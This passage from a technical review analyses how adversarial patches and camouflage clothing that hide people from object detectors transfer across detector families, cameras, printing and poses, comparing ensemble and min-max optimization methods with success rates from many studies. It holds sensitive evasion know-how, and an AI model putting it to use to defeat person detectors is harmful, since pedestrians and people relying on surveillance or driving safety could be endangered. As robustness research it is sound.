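The main numerical evidence is that the pattern's success rate on YOLOv2 stays at 89.7 per cent for overlap thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and rises only to 91.8 per cent at 0.7. Misplaced boxes would have made the rate climb with the threshold, so the steady rate suggests that the boxes disappear. It doesn't show which features the pattern suppresses, and a distracting pattern could also push the person's score below the detection threshold.

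The distinction between distraction and suppression also doesn't predict transfer in Huang and colleagues' own results. They cite their earlier method, AdvReal, as an example of distraction and AdvTexture as an example of suppression. Yet AdvReal patterns made on YOLOv2 hid more people from the newer YOLO models than AdvTexture patterns did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression makes a pattern carry over, but it doesn't show that distraction is the better strategy, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

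Huang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shapes, and they argue that suppression breaks up these shapes. But shapes alone can't explain the effect. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, repainting a pattern in other colours without changing its shapes removed nearly all of its advantage. The upside-down patch had the right colours and still did badly. An effective pattern seems to need particular colours in a particular arrangement.

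### Candidate boxes, heads and architecture

The number of candidate boxes a detector produces doesn't explain which patches transfer to it, though Cheng and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN resists YOLO patches because it has many. In Wu and colleagues' test, the YOLOv2 patch did more damage to R50-C4 than a patch optimized on R50-C4's own boxes. When Cheng and colleagues made their patch tileable, the difference between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN roughly disappeared, although the number of boxes hadn't changed. DETR models make far fewer predictions than YOLO models, yet YOLO patches tend to work badly on them. Having many boxes may still make a detector harder to attack in general.

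Huang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer between families to different "detection heads and training objectives", but they didn't test this. The head is the part of the network that turns image features into boxes and scores. The closest thing to a test comes from Wu and colleagues, whose patterns worked against Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS. These models had the same type of backbone as the study's Faster R-CNN models but different heads, so a different head alone doesn't prevent transfer.

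FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to the printed posters, although Wu and colleagues had not used it, or any other detector without reference boxes, to make their patches. They suggest that FCOS was vulnerable because it scores how close each point is to the centre of an object, and the poster covers the centre of the person. But the control posters covered the same area and failed to deceive FCOS, which counts against this explanation.

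*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* suggests that its patches transfer between YOLO models because they exploit "common architectural features". This too is a conjecture, and belonging to the same family is not enough for transfer, since most published patterns made on YOLOv2 barely affect recent YOLO models. In their 2026 paper, Bayer and colleagues suggest a different possible reason for the transfer they observed, which is that the source and target detectors have similar internal activations.

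Detectors may not need similar internals for a patch to transfer between them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on a network's input with attacks on its internal representations. If two networks give the same output for every input but represent it differently inside, an attack on the input transfers perfectly, while an attack on the representations usually fails. A patch changes the input, so two detectors of different design can share a weakness if they respond to the same pixels in the same way.

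### Shared training data and pretraining

The most careful comparison of these factors comes from a related field, deepfake detection. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognize manipulated images of faces, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network gets before it learns its task) and five sets of training data. They then compared pairs of models that shared one of these characteristics with pairs that didn't, while matching the others.

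The experiments used two attacks that add faint noise. AutoAttack is a standard combination of methods, and CW-EOT averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and added noise. Both fooled the source model more than 99 per cent of the time on average, so a weak attack can't explain weak transfer. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate on the target.

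| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four characteristics helped, but their order depended on the attack. Person-hiding patterns resemble CW-EOT in that their optimization also averages over random changes of view. If this averaging explains the difference in order, shared data and pretraining may matter more for patches than an identical backbone. This is a guess, since the two attacks differ in other ways and neither is a patch. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once and didn't measure gradients.

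The strong effect of pretraining suggests that later training on a specific task doesn't erase the sensitivities a model starts with. This is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning a public detector protects it from these patterns.

Shared training data can't explain most of the differences in how well patches transfer between person detectors. All 28 models in the 2024 study by Bayer and colleagues were trained on COCO, yet some of their patches transferred far better than others. The shared data may be one reason patches transfer at all.

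### Fine detail and smoothness

A pattern might also fail on other detectors because it is fitted too closely to the one it was optimized on. Cheng and colleagues argue that most patches work only as a whole, because the optimization adjusts every part together. In their tests with simulated occlusion, YOLOv2's AP against AdvPatch rose from 51 at an occlusion level of 0.1 to 75 at 0.3. Against their own patch, which they optimized with random blocks switched off, AP rose from 22 to 46. AdvPatch had already lost much of its effect at 0.1, since AP without occlusion was between 19 and 33.

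This experiment tested damage to the patch but kept the detector the same. Their patch also transferred much better to other YOLO models than the older AdvTexture did, as expected if dependence on exact detail hinders transfer. The comparison doesn't prove that it does, because the two methods differ in more than the switched-off blocks.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on adversarially trained classifiers transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. It mapped which pixels the models relied on and attributed the difference to ordinary models' focus on small areas, which ties a perturbation to one model. Adversarially trained models tended to rely on the same meaningful regions. The 2026 results by Bayer and colleagues agree only partly, because the gain from hardening the source detector often shrank in later rounds.

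Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which smooth perturbations transferred better than finely detailed ones. Partly for this reason, they designed AdvSerial to avoid sharp seams between its repeated tiles. Adding the seam treatment to a basic version of their method raised its success rate on YOLOv5n from 82.8 to 84.6 per cent, but they had optimized the pattern on that model, so the test does not measure transfer. Smoothness may help, but it is not enough to make a patch work, since the upside-down patch was exactly as smooth as the upright one. It is also not clearly required for transfer, since the angular Voronoi patterns kept most of their effect on other YOLO models.

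## Attacks built to work on many detectors

A pattern that fits its source detector too closely tends to fail on others. Ensemble attacks try to prevent this by optimizing the pattern against several detectors at once. Some researchers add up the detectors' losses, and others keep shifting weight towards the detector that still finds the person. A related method uses a single detector but varies it at random during the optimization. The gains on detectors left out of the optimization range from large to none. In some tests, a pattern made on one detector did better than one made on two or three.

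### Universal patterns and transferable patterns

A universal pattern works on many people in many scenes, while a transferable pattern works on many detectors. Wu and colleagues list the two as separate goals. A universal pattern may not transfer, because the optimization can average over thousands of photographs while using scores from only one detector.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, define a universal pattern as one that works on every instance of a category, such as all people. They optimized their patterns, known as UPC, against Faster R-CNN alone. Their loss attacks both stages of the detector. It reduces the number of good proposals from the first network, and it lowers the scores and distorts the boxes from the second. Another constraint keeps each pattern close to a chosen natural picture, so that it can pass for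 a print on clothing. They report that the patterns transfer well between models.

*DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) later tested a UPC pattern alongside its own patches on five detectors, using the INRIA test photographs. Two of the detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN, one with a VGG-16 backbone and the other with ResNet-50. The table gives AP for people.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
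|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 87.0 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Random noise | 76.9 | 86.0 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| UPC | 76.4 | 84.1 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| Made on YOLOv3 alone | 66.0 | 32.9 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.8 |

The UPC pattern is at most 2.4 points more effective than random noise, and on one detector it is less effective. This isn't a fair test of the whole method, because Huang, Gao and colleagues designed their patterns to cover several areas of clothing and accessories. Tan and colleagues also point to differences in the training images. The pattern also hardly affected Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used to make it, so there was little effect to transfer.

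Tan and colleagues pasted the same YOLOv3 patch onto people in 288 photographs, and it lowered YOLOv3's AP by 53 points more than noise did. The patch is universal in the usual sense that it works across many photographs, but it had almost no effect on either version of Faster R-CNN.

The terms can be confusing because Tan and colleagues call their patches "universal" for working on several detectors. The word may therefore mean that a patch works across people and scenes, across models, or both.

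### Adding up the losses

The simplest ensemble attack minimizes a sum:

$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(P)$$

Here $L_k(P)$ is the average penalty for detector $k$ when people carry pattern $P$. If a change to the pattern lowers one detector's scores and raises another's, the two effects partly cancel. The optimization therefore favours changes that work on all the detectors in the set. Researchers hope these changes also work on detectors outside it.

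Wu and colleagues tried this with YOLOv2 and R50-FPN, one of their two versions of Faster R-CNN. The last two columns of the table show detectors they left out of the optimization.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | R50-FPN | YOLOv3 (left out) | R50-C4 (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 50.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Made on R50-FPN | 22.6 | 23.5 | 40.2 | 20.9 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 21.1 |
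| Made on both | 17.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 20.0 |

The patch made on both detectors is far weaker on YOLOv3 than the one made on YOLOv2 alone, leaving an AP of 39.0 rather than 18.1. It has only 56 per cent of the effect of YOLOv3's own patch. On R50-C4 it is the strongest of the three patches, but only by about a point. Wu and colleagues also made a patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN together. It left YOLOv3 with an AP of 29.8, so it was weaker on that detector than the patch made on YOLOv2 alone, even though YOLOv3 was used to make it.

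The reason may be that R50-FPN dominated the sum. On seven of the eight detectors in the study, the patch made on both models scores within 1.6 points of the patch made on R50-FPN alone, with YOLOv2 the only clear exception. This is possibly because Wu and colleagues' formula adds up the penalties for every candidate box without dividing by the number of boxes, which gives a detector with many more boxes more influence on the pattern. This explanation is a guess from the results, since they didn't test it.

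Their ensemble patches did better in the tests on other sets of photographs, where they were the most effective overall. But the targets in those tests were R50-FPN and R50-C4, so one had the same architecture as a training model and the other had a similar one.

### Shifting weight to the detector that still finds the person

Min-max weighting is a way to stop one detector from dominating. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, and later Tan and colleagues, used essentially the same objective:

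$$\min_{P}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(P)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The weights $w_k$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The inner step chooses the weights that maximize the total, which gives the most weight to the detector with the highest loss. The outer step then changes the pattern to lower that total. The last term penalizes unequal weights. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the detector with the highest loss counts, and if $\gamma$ is very large, the method in effect averages the losses equally.

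This example uses two detectors and two candidate patterns. The loss is the highest score that a detector still gives the person, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Equal weights | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Pattern B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, pattern A is better because its average loss is lower. Under the min-max objective, the inner step gives detector 1 a weight of 0.2 and detector 2 a weight of 0.8. The weighted loss for A is then 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58, or 0.49 after subtracting the penalty of 0.09, so pattern B is better. At a detection threshold of 0.5, pattern A hides the person only from detector 1, while pattern B hides them from both.

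Neither calculation includes a third detector. If the target is a third detector that responds to patterns much as detector 1 does, pattern A might work better against it. Min-max weighting therefore aims to make a pattern work against every detector in a known set, and any benefit outside the set is still a by-product.

Xu and colleagues used it for that purpose because they expected weak transfer in front of a real camera. They simulated T-shirts in video frames and counted a success when the detector missed the wearer but found a person in ordinary clothes. A shirt made only for YOLOv2 succeeded against that detector in 74 per cent of frames, and one made only for Faster R-CNN succeeded against that detector in 61 per cent. These shirts succeeded against the other detector in only 10 to 13 per cent of frames.

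A shirt designed to fool both detectors, with equal weight given to each, succeeded in 60 per cent of frames against YOLOv2 and 32 per cent against Faster R-CNN. Min-max weighting raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 47 per cent but lowered the YOLOv2 rate to 53 per cent. Xu and colleagues tested no other detectors, so their study shows how to balance an attack between two known models but not how well such a shirt transfers to others.

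### What min-max weighting gained on other detectors

Tan and colleagues' study is more informative about transfer because they left some detectors out when making their patch. They made it on YOLOv3 and the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, and compared min-max weighting with fixed weights. The noise figures come from their main comparison.

| Patch | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | YOLOv2 (left out) |
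|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 86.0 | 87.3 | 76.9 |
| Equal weights | 82.7 | 50.3 | 78.4 |
| Fixed weights that worked best on YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 76.5 | 69.9 |
| Min-max weights | 45.1 | 47.1 | 59.6 |

With equal weights, the patch worked on Faster R-CNN but hardly at all on YOLOv3. It also resembled the patch made on Faster R-CNN alone. This fits the suspicion that R50-FPN dominated Wu and colleagues' sum. None of the five fixed weightings that Tan and colleagues tried worked well on both training models, but min-max weighting did.

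It also helped on YOLOv2, where AP was 19 points lower than with equal weights and 6 points lower than with a patch made on YOLOv3 alone. But YOLOv2 is closely related to YOLOv3, and it may not have been entirely unseen, since Tan and colleagues say they checked the patch's effect on both when choosing how fast the weights should change.

The weighting mattered less when both training models were YOLO versions. For patches made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN scored 60.9 with min-max weighting and 62.4 with an average.

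| Patch | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91.7 | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| Made on YOLOv2 alone | 49.5 | 61.1 | 73.8 |
| Made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, min-max | 44.1 | 60.9 | 72.0 |

The gain is about 5 points on YOLOv4, another relative, and 2 points or less on the two versions of Faster R-CNN. Without repeated runs, differences of that size could be due to chance. When Tan and colleagues added the VGG-16 version to the training models, the patch became much weaker on YOLOv4, whose AP rose to 70.9. The ResNet-50 version scored 75.0, no lower than before, even though the training models now included another Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues also found that adding Faster R-CNN to a YOLO source made the patch weaker on another YOLO model.

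### A weighting rule that works the other way

AdvAD, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts the weights during optimization. The paper criticizes uniform weights for causing overfitting, and DOEPatch for not being designed closely enough around how detectors work. Unlike min-max, which raises the weight of a detector with a large loss, AdvAD lowers it to avoid focusing too much on that detector. In the numerical example, AdvAD would shift weight towards detector 1, which pattern A already fools.

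The AdvAD patch was made using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN but not SSD, a one-stage detector from outside the YOLO family. On COCO images, SSD's mAP over all object classes, not just people, was 56.9 with a grey patch and 52.1 with a white one. It was 37.5 with an AdvPatch pattern made on YOLOv5 alone and 32.1 with AdvAD.

The 5-point advantage over AdvPatch can't be credited to the adaptive weights. When Zhu and colleagues removed them from AdvAD, SSD's score changed only from 32.1 to 32.2, and the scores of the two training models rose by 0.4 or less. These changes are too small to show that the weights matter, though Zhu and colleagues describe them as a consistent loss of performance.

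The advantage may not come from the second detector either, because AdvAD also changes the loss and the random variations used in the optimization. Removing the classification part of the loss made the patch slightly more effective on SSD, at 30.3, but less effective on Faster R-CNN. Another version of the patch was made on YOLOv5 and SSD, without Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN scored 33.9 against that version and 33.6 against AdvPatch, which was made on YOLOv5 alone.

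### Many variants of one detector

An ensemble attack needs several detectors, and running all of them makes the optimization slower. *T-SEA* replaces them with a self-ensemble, which varies a single source model and everything else that goes into the calculation:

$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{x} L\big(\tilde{x},\,\tilde{f},\,\tilde{P}\big)$$

The marks above the letters stand for random variation. The photograph $x$ gets small changes in size, colour and angle. The detector $f$ gets random changes in how strongly some of its internal blocks contribute, so each pass uses a slightly different model. The pattern $P$ has a random part masked out, much as in the later method of Cheng and colleagues, so that its effect can't depend on any one area.

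The argument for this comes from learning theory. The gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones tends to shrink with more examples and grow with the model's complexity. In a patch attack, the pattern is what gets trained, and the photographs and detectors together are the examples. Adding variants of the detector therefore adds examples, and masking makes the pattern simpler. But the theory assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what comes later. Variants of one YOLO model are not a fair sample of all detectors, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the pattern will work on a different family of detectors.

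With YOLOv2 as the source, T-SEA lowered the average mAP of the seven other detectors to 9.2, compared with 36.5 for AdvPatch and about 75 for a plain grey patch. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over AdvPatch came from changes to the optimization schedule and to the size of the patch during training, which lowered the average to 16.6 before the self-ensemble was added.

With YOLOv5 as the source, the researchers tested the three variations separately.

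| Patch made on YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | Average of the seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.4 | 48.3 |
| Varied photographs | 18.5 | 42.4 |
| Varied detector | 12.5 | 39.4 |
| Masked pattern | 6.8 | 32.5 |
| All three | 1.4 | 19.6 |

Varying the photographs made the patch weaker on its source detector but stronger on the others, as expected if the variation reduced overfitting. The paper labels the baseline as the version with the improved schedule, but both figures are identical to those it gives elsewhere for plain AdvPatch, so it is unclear which version the paper used. If the label is wrong, the last row may also include the benefit of the improved schedule.

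T-SEA beat AdvPatch on average with all eight source detectors, by 14 to 32 points. Its average score on the other detectors, where lower means a stronger attack, still ranged from 9 to 48 depending on the source. The T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv5 was about as strong on surveillance footage as on INRIA, averaging 19.9 and 19.6 on the other detectors, but it was weaker on COCO, where it averaged 38.9. It still beat AdvPatch, which averaged 34.1 on the surveillance footage and 52.5 on COCO.

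T-SEA performed less well in later comparisons. In Zhu and colleagues' test, it was weaker than AdvPatch on all three detectors, on both COCO and Pascal VOC images, although both patches were made using YOLOv5. This may be partly because the test scored all object classes, while the T-SEA researchers optimized their patches for people. In the AdvSerial comparison, which measured person detection, the YOLOv2 version of T-SEA had little or no effect on recent YOLO models.

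Cao and colleagues also restrict the attacker to one source model, arguing that finding and training several detectors takes a lot of resources. Their P³A attack leaves that model unchanged but broadens what the loss measures. Most person-hiding losses only lower confidence, and non-maximum suppression may then keep a less confident box that fits the person badly. P³A multiplies confidence by overlap, so the optimization acts on both. In a pilot experiment, a loss based on overlap alone failed on every image. P³A reached a practical success rate of up to 52 per cent on other models, while random patches scored 16 to 23 per cent in the main comparison.

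### Ensembles tested on a wide range of detectors

In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) train a patch against an ensemble of detectors while also making it look like a chosen picture. They describe two ways of combining the detectors' outputs, averaging them or taking the largest. Taking the largest is the extreme form of min-max, with no penalty on unequal weights. They attacked five YOLO models from versions 2 to 4 and tested transfer on YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. They report that their patches transfer better and look more natural than those from earlier methods. In their view, earlier work didn't properly explain why ensembles help, so they offer an explanation based on the same learning theory that T-SEA uses.

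The widest test on detectors left out of training used a truck rather than a person. In *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) covered a computer-rendered truck with textures trained on one, two or three YOLO models, using the models' average loss. They tested the textures on twelve other detectors. The table shows the range of average AP within each group of textures, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

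| Texture on the truck | One-stage targets | Two-stage targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green, military camouflage or random | 62–69 | 62–66 | 73–77 |
| Made on one YOLO model | 17–18 | 14–21 | 32–35 |
| Made on two or three YOLO models | 7–12 | 8–12 | 14–25 |

Every texture made on several models beat both single-model textures in all three groups. The paper counts RTMDet, a convolutional detector, as a transformer, but the result also holds for DINO, a descendant of DETR. RT-DETR was the hardest target for all but one of the textures. It scored about 80 with the plain textures, 45 and 56 with the single-model textures, and between 23 and 43 with the multi-model textures.

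Part of the gain came from combining models of different sizes. Dimitriu and colleagues found that textures made on a small YOLO model worked better on small targets, while those made on a large model worked better on large ones. A texture made using both models worked on a wider range of targets.

These results are much better than those of Wu and colleagues or Tan and colleagues. One possible reason is that all the training models were YOLO versions, so perhaps no single detector dominated the average. It may also have helped that the texture covered the whole truck, and that a truck doesn't bend or change its pose. Dimitriu and colleagues suggest adding other detector families to the training, but the results of Wu and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues give reason to doubt that adding Faster R-CNN would always help. The attack was weaker at night, when the average AP under the most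 effective texture was 26, compared with 10 by day.

Researchers who study defences have started to report worst cases across detectors too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against hiding attacks on eleven detectors and reported the mean and lowest AP for each defence. The lowest AP can be more useful to an operator, since a defence with a good mean may still fail on the operator's own detector. Without any defence, CenterNet and Deformable DETR had the lowest AP under attack. This doesn't show that patches transfer especially well to those two, because AP under attack depends partly on how accurate a detector is without a patch.

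### How different the unseen detectors were

"Unseen" means only that the researchers didn't use that detector to make the pattern. Many of the unseen detectors in these studies are closely related to the training models.

| Study | Detectors used for training | Close relatives among the unseen detectors | More distant unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main two-model patch | YOLOv2, R50-FPN | YOLOv3, R50-C4, retrained copies | None in the main comparison |
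| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2, Faster R-CNN | None tested | None tested |
| Tan and colleagues, two-YOLO patch | YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Two versions of Faster R-CNN |
| *T-SEA*, YOLOv2 patch | YOLOv2 | Five YOLO models | SSD, Faster R-CNN |
| Zhou and colleagues | Five YOLO models | YOLOv5 | SSD, Faster R-CNN |
| Dimitriu and colleagues | Two or three YOLO models | YOLOX, YOLOv10 | Ten detectors |
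| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | None tested | SSD |

Only Dimitriu and colleagues tested an ensemble on transformer detectors. T-SEA tested no transformer detectors and notes that its way of varying the detector can't be applied directly to them.

An average over all unseen detectors can hide the difference between detectors similar to the source and those unlike it. With YOLOv2 as the source, T-SEA's average mAP of 9.2 combines about 5 for the five YOLO models and about 18 for SSD and Faster R-CNN. Compared with a grey patch, the pattern lowers mAP by about 73 points on the YOLO models and 48 on the other two. The effect on those two is still strong, but their results are more relevant than the average to an operator whose detector is not a YOLO model or similar to one.

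The gap was wider when Huang and colleagues tested single-source AdvSerial patterns on all their detectors under the same conditions. The pattern made on YOLOv5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time on YOLOv2, but no pattern made on a YOLO detector in these tests succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN.

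## Whether transfer survives printing and wearing

Most of the transfer results so far come from patterns that software pasted or rendered into images. In front of a real camera, a person has to carry a printed pattern, and the printer, the lens and the camera's processing change its colours and fine detail. An attacker without access to the target detector therefore faces two losses in effectiveness, one from printing and filming the pattern and one from using it against a different detector.

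A pattern can survive each loss separately and still fail when they combine. Suppose two detectors each give a person in ordinary clothes a score of 0.9 and report anyone who scores above 0.5. On screen, a pattern lowers the score by 0.8 on the source and by 0.5 on the target. If printing and photographing the pattern removes a third of its effect, the scores are:

| | Source detector | Target detector |
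|---|---|---|
| Pattern added digitally | 0.10, missed | 0.40, missed |
| Pattern printed and photographed | 0.37, missed | 0.57, detected |

If a study reports only how well a pattern works after it has been both filmed and tested on a different detector, readers can't tell which change reduced its effect. This matters to an operator because a loss caused by the camera may shrink when the wearer comes closer or the light improves, while a loss caused by changing detectors depends on which model the operator runs.

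A printed patch can lose much of its effect on camera even when the detector stays the same. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch on YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, in a fixed indoor scene. They placed the printed patch near household objects, changed the colour of the light with a lamp, and then imitated that change digitally. YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 with the real patch under the real light and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the real patch was much weaker. Overexposure removed the real patch's effect entirely, but the digital patch worked at every brightness they tried.

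Other tests on objects had similar results. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), printed copies of digitally made patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 without a patch to 0.88, and Faster R-CNN's from 0.98 to 0.93. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a patch that worked on screen but "completely failed" on a Jeep filmed from a drone. None of these patches was on a person, so the loss of effectiveness may be larger or smaller for clothing.

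### Posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues tested their patches first as posters, then on paper dolls and finally on clothes. For the posters, they photographed each of ten patches at 15 locations, from two distances and at two heights, which gave 60 photographs per patch and 630 in total, including the control photographs.

The optimized posters worked better than the control posters, and patches that did well on screen tended to do well in print. But all the printed patches lost some of their effect, and they hardly affected R50-FPN, one of the two versions of Faster R-CNN. On screen, the YOLOv2 patch had worked slightly better on R50-FPN than that model's own patch, and at least two of the printed patches were optimized using R50-FPN. Poor transfer between detectors therefore can't fully explain why the posters had so little effect on it. Printing the patches and viewing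 them through a camera probably weakened them more on R50-FPN than on the other models.

Wu and colleagues used paper dolls to find out where the effect was lost. They printed 20 COCO photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them and photographed the result. The patches hid the dolls from YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters had hidden real people. Since the dolls were flat and the printouts faithful, they concluded that the imaging process causes most of the loss, through pixelation, compression and the camera's processing. They had also suspected that the artificial edge around a pasted patch helps digital attacks, and the doll test doesn't rule that out. The test also used few images and only one detector.

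In the clothing test, one person wore eight different shirts at ten locations. Wu and colleagues photographed each shirt 40 times, from the front and back and at two distances, for a total of 360 photographs including controls. Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about 50 per cent of photographs, but the patterns did not transfer well to other detectors. With 40 photographs, a rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if results from the same location tend to be alike.

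FCOS, the detector most vulnerable to the posters, was quite robust against the shirts, so the poster test was a poor guide to which detectors a shirt would fool. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the training photographs than a poster does. Simulating crumpled fabric during the optimization made the patches worse, both on screen and on shirts, probably because it made the optimization harder.

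### Six cameras and one detector

If the imaging process causes most of the loss, a pattern that works with one camera may fail with another. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), using two standalone cameras and four smartphones. They photographed each of six patches 20 times with each camera, for a total of 720 photographs. Every test used the same YOLOv5 model, fine-tuned on INRIA photographs.

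Their own method simulates a camera's internal processing. It alternates between adjusting the patch to hide the person and adjusting the simulated camera settings to make the patch fail, so the finished patch has to work under unfavourable settings too. The table shows how often each patch hid the person.

| Patch | Lowest rate on any camera | Highest rate on any camera | All six cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
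| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 0% | 35% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Their method without the simulated camera | 55% | 85% | 70.0% |
| Their full method | 90% | 100% | 95.8% |

AdvPatch succeeded in 35 per cent of the photographs from the Canon camera and in none from the iPhone, so a physical test with a single camera can be misleading. If Wei and colleagues used the published AdvPatch, which was developed against YOLOv2, its low success rates are also partly due to the transfer between detectors.

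T-SEA hid the person in only one of 120 photographs. On screen, it had lowered AP to 21.2, while the full method lowered it only to 37.7. Wei and colleagues found that it mostly made the detector draw several boxes on the same person. This lowers AP, but they count any such box as a detection, even if it covers only half the body.

The full method hid 54 per cent of people in the digital test and 96 per cent in the physical test. Printing is unlikely to have made the patch stronger, so the physical test was probably easier. It used photographs of one participant carrying the patch, whereas the digital test used 855 people in varied street scenes.

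Wei and colleagues argue that camera processing naturally weakens patches, but their figures don't consistently show this. Four simulated camera settings raised their patch's digital success rate from 54 per cent to between 57 and 74 per cent, and AdvPatch's from 20 to between 23 and 38 per cent. Wu and colleagues had listed compression among the likely causes of the loss of effectiveness, but when Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the photographs, the success rates of two simplified versions of their patch rose from about 70 to about 90 per cent.

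These results show transfer between cameras, not between detectors. The closest test of a different detector used copies of YOLOv5 that Wei and colleagues had adversarially trained. The full method's success rate fell from 96 per cent to between 0 and 11 per cent against these copies, which lost at most one point of clean AP. This supports the digital results for PBCAT, although Wei and colleagues trained and tested their copies on the same kind of patch.

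### Patterns that fail on their own source

Clothing also moves, folds and turns away from the camera. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimized camouflage clothing for views from a drone and compared it with earlier methods on computer-rendered people in many poses. The table shows some of the success rates, measured at an overlap threshold of 0.1. Yan and colleagues use the name AdvCamou for AdvCaT, the camouflage method from the PBCAT tests.

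| Pattern made on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | FCOS | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 2.7% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 47.8% | 0.1% | 36.6% |
| AdvTexture | 12.1% | 8.2% | 19.2% | 12.1% | 39.4% | 12.2% | 37.3% |
| AdvCaT | 3.6% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 31.4% |
| UV-Attack | 43.3% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 11.9% | 37.0% | 5.1% | 48.7% |
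| VFACamou | 93.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 40.3% | 66.1% | 56.3% | 78.4% |

The first three rows can't show whether the older patterns transfer, because Faster R-CNN itself detects 88 to 97 per cent of the people wearing them. The low rates on other detectors are therefore not evidence that those detectors resist transfer.

The high rates in those rows aren't evidence of transfer either. The AdvPatch pattern made on Faster R-CNN appears to succeed 47.8 per cent of the time on YOLOv8, while the one made on YOLOv8 itself succeeds only 28.4 per cent of the time. YOLOv8 and SSD may miss many of these rendered people whatever they wear, but the comparison didn't include ordinary clothing to check this. YOLOv9 detected almost everyone wearing the AdvPatch and AdvCaT patterns, so VFACamou's 56.3 per cent on that model is better evidence of transfer than its higher rate on SSD.

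The older patterns do well in some tests. In the PBCAT tests, AdvCaT lowered an ordinary Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.3. *UV-Attack* helps explain the difference between tests. It tested AdvCaT on Fast R-CNN, the pattern's own source model, and the pattern succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time when the rendered person kept a fixed pose, but only 25.5 per cent when the pose varied. Changes in pose can therefore remove most of a pattern's effect even when the pattern is not printed and the detector stays the same.

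The size of the person probably matters too. When Yan and colleagues stopped varying the person's size during optimization, their method's success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 93.0 to 59.0 per cent. AdvTexture's success rate also rises with the overlap threshold, from 12.1 per cent at 0.1 to 62.2 per cent at 0.5, so many of the people it failed to hide at 0.1 evidently got a misplaced box.

VFACamou transfers less well when YOLOv8 is the source detector. Its success rate is then 66.9 per cent on YOLOv8 itself and ranges from 13.6 to 78.7 per cent on the other seven detectors. UV-Attack does better on five of those seven, although Yan and colleagues write that their method consistently beats the earlier ones.

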